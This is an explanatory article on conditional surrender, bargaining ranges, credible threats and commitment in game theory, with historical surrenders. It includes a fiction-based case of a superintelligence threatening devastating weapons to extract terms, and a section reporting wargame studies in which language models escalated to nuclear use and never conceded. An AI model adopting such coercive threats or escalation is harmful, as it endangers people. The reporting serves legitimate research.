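# Conditional surrender and commitment in bargaining between agents that model each other

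## Background: bargaining, threats and prediction

In a conditional surrender, a side that expects to lose a contest gives it up in return for stated terms, and backs its demand with the harm it could still do. Suppose a weaker agent can foresee that it would lose a war, and a stronger agent can foresee that it would win but lose troops, time and part of whatever the war is about. Both would prefer some settlement to fighting. The weaker agent can offer not to fight in return for concessions, and if both can predict how the war would go, they may be able to agree on terms before it starts. The phrase "conditional surrender" comes from a story by the writer Scott Alexander, in which a young superintelligence bargains this way with its model of an older one. The problem is older than the story, and economists, students of war and decision theorists have each worked on parts of it.

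Two sides in a war can both want a settlement and still fail to reach one. Usually both would prefer any of several settlements to more fighting, but they disagree about which to choose. The weaker side's threat to fight on may also be hard to believe if fighting on would mostly hurt that side. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has exact terms for these problems.

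### Utility and the bargaining problem

Game theorists describe what an agent wants with numbers called utilities. For ranking sure outcomes, any numbers in the right order will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives three goods the values 3, 2 and 1, and then the values 7,326, 12.6 and -1,000,000, which represent the same ranking. But the outcome of a war is uncertain, and for choices between uncertain outcomes, the sizes of the differences between utilities matter too. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) therefore uses utilities of the kind that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had built from choices between lotteries. If an agent is indifferent between a certain settlement and a coin toss between victory and defeat, the settlement's utility is halfway between the utilities of victory and defeat. In general, the utility of getting A with probability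 p and B otherwise is p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B). Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent, so one agent's 10 is not automatically worth the same as another's.

A bargaining problem arises when two agents could both gain from an agreement and more than one agreement is possible. Its description includes the pair of utilities that each possible agreement would give the agents, and the pair they would get if they don't agree. In a dispute that could end in war, this second pair is the conflict payoffs, which are what each side expects to get if they reach no agreement and fight.

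Nash's own example is a trade between Bill and Jack, who each value some of the other's things more than their own. If they don't trade, each gains zero. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and keeps a box, while Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife and keeps a hat. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. An outcome is Pareto efficient when neither side could do better without making the other worse off. A war that harms both sides is inefficient whenever they could have divided the spoils in the same proportions without fighting. Nash assumed that rational bargainers would reach an efficient outcome. He also assumed that equally placed bargainers should gain equally, and that removing options nobody would have chosen should not change the result. Only one outcome meets all of these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two gains (12 × 5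 = 60 for Bill and Jack).

Nash acknowledged that this picture is idealised. His bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and each has full knowledge of the other's preferences. He also restricted the 1950 paper to cases where neither side can affect the other's welfare without its consent, which rules out war. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the treatment to situations where threats can play a role. The conflict payoffs are then no longer fixed, because a side can try to shift them by threatening to fight in a more damaging way.

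### The game of Chicken

In a game, each player picks a strategy, and the payoffs depend on everyone's choices. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

Chicken is the standard small model of a standoff. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff.

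| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 dares** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 |
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Driver 1 does better to swerve if driver 2 will dare (1 against -9), and to dare if driver 2 will swerve (5 against 3). So there are two equilibria in which the drivers don't randomise, and in each, one driver dares and the other swerves. Both swerving is Pareto efficient and looks fair, but it isn't an equilibrium, since either driver could then get 5 by daring.

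A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies, meaning that the players choose at random with fixed odds. If driver 2 dares with probability p, driver 1 expects -9p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 14p, from daring and p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, from swerving. The two are equal at p = 1/6. When each driver dares with that probability, neither can do better by changing strategy, and each expects about 2.67. They crash 1 time in 36, and those crashes account for all of the shortfall from the 3 that each would get if both always swerved. A worse crash makes the mixed equilibrium better for both drivers. With -99 in place of -9, each dares only 1 time in 51, crashes fall to 1 in 2,601, and each driver expects about 2.96.

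The theory doesn't determine which of these equilibria the drivers will reach. In some games the choice is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two equilibria, one paying both players 10 and the other paying both 1, where sensible players would surely choose the first. In Chicken, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and because the matrix is symmetric, any argument for one driver's favourite works equally well for the other's. The mixed equilibrium treats the drivers alike, but they sometimes crash. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that if each player follows the equilibrium that suits them best, the combined strategies may not form an equilibrium and may lead to a bad outcome. In Chicken, both drivers would go straight and crash. A public coin toss to decide who swerves would give each driver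 an average of 3 with no crashes, but the drivers would first have to agree to obey the coin.

### Threats that are not worth carrying out

The drivers choose at the same moment, whereas a threat normally involves moves in sequence. One side acts, and the other then decides whether to carry out its threat.

Suppose a stronger side can seize a border town or leave it alone. The weaker side has announced that if the town is seized, it will burn the harbour both sides use. If the stronger side leaves the town alone, it gets 2 and the weaker side gets 4. If it seizes the town and the weaker side burns the harbour, both get 0. If it seizes the town and the weaker side doesn't burn the harbour, the stronger side gets 4 and the weaker side gets 1.

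Backward induction solves a game like this from the end. Once the town has fallen, the weaker side gets 0 if it burns the harbour and 1 if it doesn't, so it doesn't burn it. The stronger side can work this out in advance. It takes the town because that gives it 4, rather than the 2 it would get otherwise.

The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the threat works. The stronger side leaves the town alone, and the weaker side's strategy is to burn the harbour if the town falls. Against that strategy, leaving the town alone is the stronger side's best response (2 against 0). The weaker side gets its 4 and never has to burn anything, so it has no reason to change its strategy either. But this equilibrium depends on the weaker side's threat to harm itself, which it would not carry out. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter requirement that excludes such equilibria. A subgame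 is the part of a game that starts at some point in the play and includes everything that could follow. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The equilibrium with the threat is not subgame perfect, because burning the harbour is not the weaker side's best response in the subgame that begins after the seizure.

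A threat is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. The threat to burn the harbour isn't credible unless the weaker side can bind itself beforehand. A small change to the payoffs would also make it credible. If burning the harbour denied the enemy a useful base and so gave the weaker side 2 instead of 0, the weaker side would burn it, and the stronger side would leave the town alone.

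Theorists dispute whether backward induction is always the right way to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with a three-move game. Ann can stop or pass, then Bob can stop or pass, then Ann makes the last choice. Backward induction has Ann stop at once. Now suppose she passes. If Bob had been certain that both of them were rational, that Ann knew this, that she knew he knew it and so on, he would have been certain that she would not pass. He must now give up at least one of these beliefs, and what he should do next depends on which. He might treat her pass as a mistake with no bearing on her later choices, or as evidence about how she will play her last move. In the second case, Ann may have had a reason to pass. The entry attributes the apparently contradictory answers in the literature to different assumptions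 about how players revise their beliefs. The harbour game is too short for this problem to arise, because the weaker side moves last and needs no view about the stronger side's reasoning. The problem could matter a lot in a longer contest, where a side that keeps fighting when backward induction would have it surrender leaves its opponent unsure what sort of agent it is facing.

### Three ways of modelling an opponent

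So far each side has simply worked out what the other would do. Different ways of doing this yield different knowledge.

The most familiar way to predict an opponent is to reason from its incentives. The modeller writes down the opponent's options and payoffs, assumes that it will do the best it can for itself, and solves the game. This works on people, firms and governments, and needs no access to anyone's thoughts. The result is a prediction of what a rational agent in that position would do. The harbour game has only one such prediction, while Chicken has three. The method also depends on the modeller describing the game correctly, and real players may be unsure who else is involved, what the others can do, what they want and which moves they have already made.

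Simulation means running a copy of the opponent in the situation and watching what it does. Nobody can do this to a human opponent, but source code determines how an AI agent behaves. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that others can therefore predict such an agent reliably in certain cases. The simulator needs no theory of what the opponent wants, but how much it learns depends on whether it can also reproduce the opponent's source of randomness. Their example is a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by picking each move with probability 1/3. A simulator that can predict the robot's random number generator wins every time, while one that can't learns only the probabilities, which give it no advantage.

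The same gap appears in Chicken, where it can be measured. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, define the value of simulating as the extra utility a player gains by responding to the opponent's actual move, compared with the best it could do knowing only the odds. Against a driver who dares 1 time in 6, a player who sees the actual move gets a payoff of 1 by swerving in that one case and 5 by daring in each of the other five, an average of about 4.33. Without the simulation, it expects 2.67. Learning the exact move therefore adds about 1.67, while learning the odds adds nothing. These figures hold only while the opponent keeps daring 1 time in 6, which it may not do if it suspects it is being simulated.

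Reading an opponent's code gives access to its whole decision rule, including how it would react to each thing the modeller might do. A single simulation shows only what the opponent does in one situation. An agent is readable when others can predict or verify its decision rule in this way. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that programs with access to each other's source code must still infer behaviour for themselves, while a simulation shows it directly. Some inferences are easy. For example, a program can check whether its opponent's code is identical to its own. Others may be so hard that the reader ends up running the code anyway.

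### When both sides do it

Predicting an opponent is harder when the opponent is also predicting you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them on the far side. One bridge is safe, one has falling rocks that kill 10% of the time, and one has cobras that kill 20% of the time. The safe bridge looks best, so the pursuer will expect the fugitive to use it, and the fugitive should therefore risk the rocks. But the pursuer can follow that reasoning too, which gives the fugitive a reason to change bridges again, and so on. According to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed the same kind of loop between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, and concluded that Holmes already had a 48% chance of dying when his train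 left Victoria Station.

Such a figure can be calculated by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change after learning the other's. This avoids following the circular reasoning step by step. In equilibrium, the fugitive takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocky one 33% and the cobra bridge 37%. He then gets across alive about 60% of the time wherever the pursuer waits, even if she knows these probabilities. Chicken has the opposite problem, because its reasoning can settle in two ways. "I will dare because you will swerve because you expect me to dare" is stable, and so is the same sentence with the drivers exchanged.

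Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that if two programs each begin by running the other, neither ever finishes. One fix is for a program to skip this step with a small probability. They describe a program of Oesterheld's that does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The program cooperates outright with probability 1%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Against itself, it is certain to stop, after 99 nested runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies that result, so both players cooperate.

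This works because the programs copy each other's moves. Suppose instead that two programs play Chicken, and each swerves outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other program and makes the best response to its move. The move then alternates between swerve and dare at each level of simulation, so a program's final move depends on whether its chain has an odd or even number of levels. Each program dares just under half the time. They crash in about a quarter of their meetings, and each has an expected payoff close to zero, far below the 2.67 of the mixed equilibrium.

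An agent that others can simulate may be unsure whether it is the real agent or a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with a game in which player 1 can give player 2 $10, which is tripled on the way, and player 2 can then send some of it back. Ordinarily, player 2 would have no reason to return any of the $30. But it might be a simulation that player 1 is running to find out whether the real player 2 would return money. If so, returning some leads player 1 to give the real player 2 the money in the first place. How much player 2 should return depends on how likely it thinks it is to be a simulation. That depends on how often player 1 simulates, which in turn depends partly on what player 1 expects player 2 to do.

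## What a conditional surrender is and why a stronger side may accept it

In Scott Alexander's *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2011, reposted in 2017), a machine called 9-tsiak wakes near the centre of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. Its makers built it to maximise a quantity called A, and within milliseconds it is looking for anything in the universe that might stop it. The universe is 12.8 billion years old, so 9-tsiak is almost certainly not the first superintelligence. One even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead in resources and computing power and would probably regard 9-tsiak as a competitor, so 9-tsiak puts the probability of its destruction at about 1.

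9-tsiak then considers what it could do before it lost. Over thousands of years it could build weapons that leave whole regions of space dead, plagues that work against a rival's values, and artillery that shortens the life of the universe. These weapons would not save it, but they might make destroying it harmful enough to an enemy that the enemy would grant some small concessions. If 9-tsiak could eventually negotiate a surrender, it sees no reason to wait. It walls off part of its mind, simulates the older superintelligence it most fears, and presents its terms to the simulation. It asks for a considerable area of space in which to maximise A, and threatens otherwise to do as much harm as it can to the other's values within one parsec (about three light years).

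A human government facing defeat could reason in much the same way, apart from the simulation. One weakness in the plan is that the weapons don't exist yet, so a rival that knew about it would have a reason to arrive before they were built. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, describe this problem as a leading explanation of war. When power is about to shift quickly, the side that is gaining can't credibly promise not to use its new strength later. 9-tsiak's plan works only if the older machine is too far away to arrive before the weapons exist.

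### What counts as a conditional surrender

In a conditional surrender, a side that expects to lose but can still do harm offers to stop fighting in return for stated terms.

In an unconditional surrender, the loser also stops fighting, but the victor promises nothing in return. The victor may still be generous, but no agreement requires it to be. A truce stops the fighting but leaves the dispute open, and both sides keep their forces and can start again. In a compromise between equals, neither side expects to lose, and each gets a large share because it might have won. The loser in a conditional surrender gets its share mostly because the victor would lose a lot in defeating it.

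It can be hard to tell a conditional surrender from extortion. An extortionist threatens harm that it would have no reason to cause except to gain a concession, and its victim would be better off if the extortionist had never appeared. A country that resists an invasion also harms the invader, but it would resist even if nobody were negotiating. 9-tsiak's offer resembles both, because defending its own star would be ordinary resistance, but a weapon designed to ruin whatever the other side values is mainly useful for making threats. An agent might sensibly refuse all extortion, to avoid attracting more of it, and still accept a defender's conditional surrender.

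### The bargaining range

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why some acceptable settlement should exist. Because war is inefficient, both sides prefer some divisions of what they are disputing to fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

Suppose a stronger side, S, and a weaker side, W, dispute 100 units of territory. S would win a war with probability 0.9, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would reduce S's payoff by the equivalent of 15 units and W's by the equivalent of 5. S's conflict payoff is therefore 0.9 × 100 − 15 = 75, and W's is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. Both sides do better than war if they agree that W keeps more than 5 but fewer than 25 units. W is indifferent between the settlement and war at 5 units, and S is indifferent at 25.

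In general, if S wins with probability p and the war costs the two sides c(S) and c(W), W's share can lie anywhere from 100(1 − p) − c(W) to 100(1 − p) + c(S). The width of this range equals the total cost of the war, here 20 units, so the range would shrink to a single point if war cost nothing.

This is why S may accept terms from an opponent it would probably beat. If W keeps 15 units, S gets 85, which is 10 more than it expects from fighting. S doesn't have to care about W to prefer this.

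An unconditional surrender might leave W with nothing. W expects 5 from fighting, so it would rather fight, which leaves S with an expected 75. If S could have had 85 from a settlement in which W kept 15, it loses 10 units by insisting on total surrender. The demand can succeed if W's position is bad enough. For example, if S has a 0.97 chance of victory, W's conflict payoff is 3 − 5 = −2, and W would rather surrender with nothing than fight. But S would still let W keep up to 18 units to avoid the war, so W would be surrendering without using its remaining leverage.

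The range doesn't determine which division the sides will agree on. Nash's solution gives W 15 units, the middle of the range. But if S could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could offer W barely more than 5.

These figures also assume that every unit of territory is equally valuable. A reader called aphyer, commenting on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, pointed out that a machine with such a goal would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half of it. A machine that valued each additional unit less than the last would have much more reason to settle. In the territory example, even a machine that values every unit equally should settle, because war causes losses. Diminishing returns would widen the range of settlements both sides would accept.

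### Being able to hurt without being able to win

Now suppose W gets weapons that could do 15 more units of damage to S without making W any more likely to win. S's conflict payoff falls from 75 to 60, so S would now let W keep as much as 40. W's own conflict payoff is still 5.

| Situation | S's conflict payoff | W's conflict payoff | What W can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 75 | 5 | 5 to 25 |
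| W can do 15 more damage to S | 60 | 5 | 5 to 40 |
| The same, but the damage costs W another 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 to 40 |
| W's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.25 instead | 60 | 20 | 20 to 40 |
| W can ruin half the territory if it loses | 30 | 5 | 5 to 70 |

The new weapons raise only the most W can ask for, while a better chance of winning also raises the least it would accept. S's conflict payoff is 60 in both cases, but in the middle of the range W would keep 22.5 units with the extra weapons and 30 with the better chance of winning. If using the weapons would also hurt W, the middle falls to 20. All of this assumes that S finds W's threat to use the weapons credible.

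How much damage a losing side can do depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier. Luke Perrin, another reader of the story, considered two machines that each control many star systems. If attack is very easy, the weaker machine might be able to destroy 99% of the stronger one's systems as well as its own. Either machine could then ruin both, and Perrin expected them to split everything about equally, even if the stronger one had to hand over some of its own systems. If attack is very hard, the weaker machine can burn its own systems but can't touch the other's, and Perrin thought the stronger one could probably extort some resources from the weaker one. If nothing can destroy resources quickly, the weaker machine has no leverage and should use what it has until the stronger one takes it.

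Even when attack is hard, the weaker machine may have more leverage than Perrin's account implies. In the last row of the table, for example, W can't do any extra damage to what S already owns, but it can spoil half of what S is fighting for. Victory is then worth only 50 units to S before subtracting its losses from the war, and S would let W keep up to 70 to get the rest intact.

Other readers disagreed about which case is realistic. One thought attack would nearly always be easier, since even humans can build missiles with hydrogen bombs. Perrin replied that most of a star system's resources are in the star's energy, which is hard to destroy. Another reader argued that powerful lasers could shoot down missiles from very far away. The first reader then suggested that a weak machine could fire fast, dense projectiles at a strong one indefinitely. Even if none got through, the strong machine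 would have to keep using energy to stop them, and might lose less by giving up a share. In the territory example, this counts among S's losses from war, so it widens the range in W's favour.

### Four surrenders in the Second World War

Paul Kecskemeti, a social scientist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military, studied how governments had surrendered in his book *Strategic Surrender* (1958). Amrine's (1958) review, also titled *Strategic Surrender*, reports that Kecskemeti saw surrender as an agreement to skip the last round of fighting. The loser gives up its remaining ability to fight, and both sides avoid the losses of the final battles. He distinguished tactical surrenders, in which surrounded or starving units give up, from strategic surrender, which ends the whole war. His main claim was that a loser still has some bargaining power, and he tested it on the surrenders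 of France, Italy, Germany and Japan.

France surrendered to Germany in 1940 while it still had a fleet. It kept partial sovereignty, and Germany avoided a slow final campaign. This looks like a clear conditional surrender, but *Concluding a War*, another review of Kecskemeti's book, argues that France was in effect totally defeated and that only the later Allied victory saved it from the consequences. Germany occupied the rest of the country in November 1942, so the terms lasted only as long as Germany chose to keep them.

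In 1943, the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from Italy, but this conflicted with their aim of preserving some Italian forces to use against Germany. To do that, they had to deal with the king and the prime minister, Pietro Badoglio, and Italy eventually became a "cobelligerent" on the Allied side. According to an aide, General Eisenhower thought he could have dealt with the Italians faster in the days of sailing ships, when he wouldn't have had to wait for Washington and London to agree.

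Kecskemeti considered Germany's the only truly unconditional surrender of the four. Even so, the caretaker government under Admiral Karl Dönitz helped many Germans escape the Russian advance by choosing where and when to stop fighting, though the Allies never granted this as a term. German units surrendered readily to the British and Americans while others kept fighting the Russians in the east, and Amrine quotes Kecskemeti's estimate that two and a half to three million soldiers and civilians escaped this way.

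Kecskemeti thought a better surrender policy might have ended the war with Japan much earlier. He also argued that the atomic bombs had not significantly changed Japanese attitudes. Amrine, who was about to publish a book on the decision to use the bombs, thought this overstated the case.

Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered when it did. The Allies' Potsdam declaration of July 1945 demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and left the emperor's future open. On 10 August, after both bombs and the Soviet declaration of war, Japan offered to accept if the emperor kept his prerogatives. The Allies replied that he would be subject to their commander, Japan accepted, and he stayed on the throne. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives the Soviet attack more weight than the bombs, partly because it ended Japan's hope that Moscow would help it get better terms. Richard Frank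 argues that Japan's leaders were not close to surrendering before August because they expected to make an invasion so bloody that the United States would offer more. If he is right, an earlier promise about the emperor might not have been enough for Japan's army.

Kecskemeti objected to demanding unconditional surrender partly because it causes extra fighting. He also argued that a victor that refuses to deal with the enemy's government is waiting for that government to fall, and if it does, nobody may be left with the authority to order a surrender.

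A side can still have a good reason to insist on total victory. It may fear that its enemy will accept peace and attack again later, according to an author's account on the website Rorotoko of their book on how wars end. Occupying the enemy or replacing its government removes that danger. In the territory example, if S expects to lose 10 units to future attacks by leaving W in place, S would let W keep at most 15 units instead of 25. If the expected loss is more than 20, no settlement leaves both sides better off than war, and S would be right to refuse W's conditional surrender.

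Kecskemeti also considered a power that could destroy all of its enemy's military capability in a first strike. He thought this might lead to surrender without fighting, but the loser would have almost no bargaining power. In the territory example, if S were certain to win without losses, its conflict payoff would be 100 and it would have no reason to leave W anything. 9-tsiak is in W's position until it thinks of its weapons.

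A news story caused a political row over the book by suggesting that the Pentagon was funding studies of when the United States should surrender. Congress banned spending on any study of defeat or surrender, according to the Military Wiki. However, Kecskemeti had written about surrenders to the United States and its allies, and to Germany, not about a surrender by the United States.

### When to surrender, and why sides fight anyway

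If a loser's terms depend on the harm it could still do, a side that is sure it will lose should usually offer terms while it is still dangerous. Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) models fighting and bargaining as simultaneous, and finds that the terms of a settlement depend on the military position when the sides agree. This explains why armies often rush to take ground just before an armistice. Suppose W loses a major battle, so that S's chance of victory rises to 0.95 and finishing the war would cost S only 5 more units. W could then keep between 0 and 10 units, whereas before the battle it could have kept up to 25.

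*Deciding on Defeat*, a University of Notre Dame dissertation, argues that when leaders come to feel highly vulnerable, their states surrender or quit before their forces are destroyed. On this view, a weak side whose leaders wrongly feel secure may keep fighting long after it should have offered terms.

A bargaining range makes a settlement possible but doesn't guarantee one, even between sides that know each other's strength exactly. In the model in Branislav Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003), both sides have complete information and a peaceful equilibrium exists, but there are also equilibria in which they fight a costly war. Avoidable wars are usually explained by each side knowing something the other doesn't and having reasons to bluff about it, but the model shows that they can happen without either condition.

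### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Language models have played leaders who were losing a war and could give way. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as heads of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning during these games.

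On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not, and then chose an action. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of these options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more severe, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

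Eight of the 30 options involved giving way, from a "minimal concession" to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of choices). Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account of the results, that losing models "escalated or died trying".

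Threats usually did not make an opponent retreat. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including announcements and threats as well as strikes, that had a following turn. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. The rate was lower after the use of tactical nuclear weapons, at 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. Explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" led to de-escalation 27% of the time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

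GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it usually said it would show restraint and then did. The other models learned to rely on this and escalated past the point where they expected GPT-5.2 to follow. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against them, despite having the stronger nuclear forces. Its weapons gave it little bargaining power because its opponents didn't expect it to use them.

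GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with deadlines. In one of them, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons, launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, and GPT-5.2's earlier restraint had made the attack harder to foresee.

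The rules of the game may explain much of the result, although Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models think any concession would ruin their reputation. The game defined complete surrender as "unconditional withdrawal with reparations", and the smaller concessions on the list were also one-sided. Leaders could propose terms in their public statements but could not make them binding. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and damage from the fighting weakened a side's forces without counting against its final score. Fighting therefore did not reduce the total score the two sides had to divide, so the bargaining range had no width. A leader who surrendered was certain to lose, while one who escalated might still win, and the lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games. In the territory example, W also refuses to surrender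 when surrender leaves it with nothing.

The instructions also encouraged the models to stand firm. One leader was "acutely aware of the need to project strength", and the other had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. In one scenario, allies would defect if the leader appeared weak. In another, the winner took a whole mining concession, leaving the loser with nothing. A model that never gave way in these games was partly playing the role it had been given.

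There were also only 21 games, which Payne acknowledges can't establish all of the findings with statistical confidence. Payne also acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the scenarios they came with. Each model played only one game against its own copy, which is too few to show how two identical agents usually behave. No people played the game, so nobody knows whether human leaders would have used the eight concessions. Newer models have since replaced the three that played.

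### Replies and later tests

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blamed this kind of behaviour on the text that models learn from, which covers coercion and deterrence much more than de-escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a small test that points to the design of the games instead. They put two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute into a crisis, and let the AI players set their own goals and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, even when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was instead explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

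League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and say they can't distinguish their explanation from Panda and Reddie's. Their games differed from Payne's in the goals and the form of the moves, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Still, their result makes Payne's weak evidence that language models will never back down.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which decisive victories were rare and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining under severe damage. Payne's rules produced a winner in every game, so simulations that can end in a bargain are a better place to look for conditional surrender.

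Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published in December, describes a much larger test. The company and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, collected about 380,000 responses from eight models to 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. On questions about escalation, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time and others only 8%. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43% of questions, on average. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. With this much variation, a single game between two models is weak evidence of how either would usually behave.

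Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames run with language models should not inform military plans or policy without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now such games are best used to find failures in the models. Scale AI recommends checking whether a multiple-choice test leaves out answers that models would otherwise give. Payne's list had such a gap, because a losing leader could withdraw but could not make withdrawal conditional on getting something in return.

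## What makes a threat or a promise credible

A conditional surrender works only if the victor believes the loser's threat to go on doing harm unless it gets its terms, and the loser believes the victor's promise to keep those terms once the loser has disarmed. When the time comes, either may do better by going back on its word. In the harbour game, the weaker side's threat failed because burning the harbour after the town had fallen would only have made things worse for that side. A side in that position can make itself believed by changing what it will later want or be able to do.

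### How giving up options can help

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) considers two bargainers who know each other's limits. Whatever settlement they discuss, at least one of them would accept something worse, and the other knows it. So neither can make an offer credible just by calling it final.

Schelling argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a public, enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now leave the buyer worse off than walking away. At $17,000, for example, the buyer would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller can therefore only take $16,000 or keep the house.

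The same move works in the territory example, where both sides prefer a settlement to war if W keeps between 5 and 25 units. If W could bind itself to fight unless it kept 24, S would give W the 24, because the remaining 76 are worth more to S than a war worth 75. If S bound itself first to leave W only 6, W would take the 6, because war is worth 5 to it. When commitments are perfectly binding, the side that commits first gets nearly the whole benefit of avoiding the war. If both commit to incompatible demands before learning of the other's commitment, they fight.

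In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having this idea as a graduate student and then seeing it constantly in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book that first appeared in 1960, separates several moves that people often lump together.

An unconditional commitment fixes what a player will do, which amounts to moving first. In Chicken, a driver who is visibly going too fast to stop has committed to daring, and the other driver can only choose between swerving for a payoff of 1 and crashing for a payoff of -9.

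A threat commits a player to respond to the other side's misbehaviour by doing something it would, at that point, prefer not to do. The weaker side in the harbour game needs to threaten to burn the harbour if the stronger side takes the town. Burning it in advance would not help, because the stronger side would then have nothing left to lose by taking the town.

A warning announces something the speaker would want to do anyway if the listener didn't comply. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is usually a warning, and saying that you will shoot is usually a threat. In the version of the harbour game where the weaker side gets a payoff of 2 from burning the harbour, announcing the burning is a warning, and the weaker side only has to make sure the stronger side knows the payoffs.

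A promise is a commitment that the other side can enforce or release, so it needs backing that the other side controls. A threat needs backing that its target doesn't control, because the target would always release the threatener if it could.

A threat often needs an accompanying promise. Schelling imagines one man with a gun and six bullets holding up twenty others. They could overpower him, but might lose six people. They can disarm him without losing anyone if he believes that they will rush him if he keeps the gun and that they won't kill him if he gives it up. If he doubts their promise, their threat gives him no reason to surrender.

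A penalty for failing to carry out a threat can make the threat credible, and it doesn't have to be enormous. Once the town has fallen, the weaker side gets 1 for sparing the harbour and 0 for burning it, so any penalty above 1 for sparing it makes burning it the better choice. The stronger side then expects 0 from attacking and 2 from staying away, so it stays away, and the weaker side never incurs the penalty.

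Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a plausible threat as one that would hurt its target more than the threatener. Schelling rejected this. If the weaker side carries out its threat to burn the harbour, it loses 4 compared with peace and the stronger side loses only 2, yet the threat still works if the stronger side believes it. The threatener's own losses do matter if the other side might trigger the threat by mistake. Without a threat, the weaker side gets 1. With a binding threat, it gets 4 if the stronger side heeds it and 0 otherwise, so the threat is worth making if the chance of failure is below 75%. If burning the harbour left the weaker side with -10 instead of 0, that limit would fall to about 21%.

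### Ways of binding oneself

An army that burns the bridge behind it physically removes its option to retreat. It then has to fight, so its enemy must either fight it or leave it alone. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. A commitment leaves that chance with the other side, so it works only if the other side notices it in time. An army that has misjudged its enemy also can't undo the commitment.

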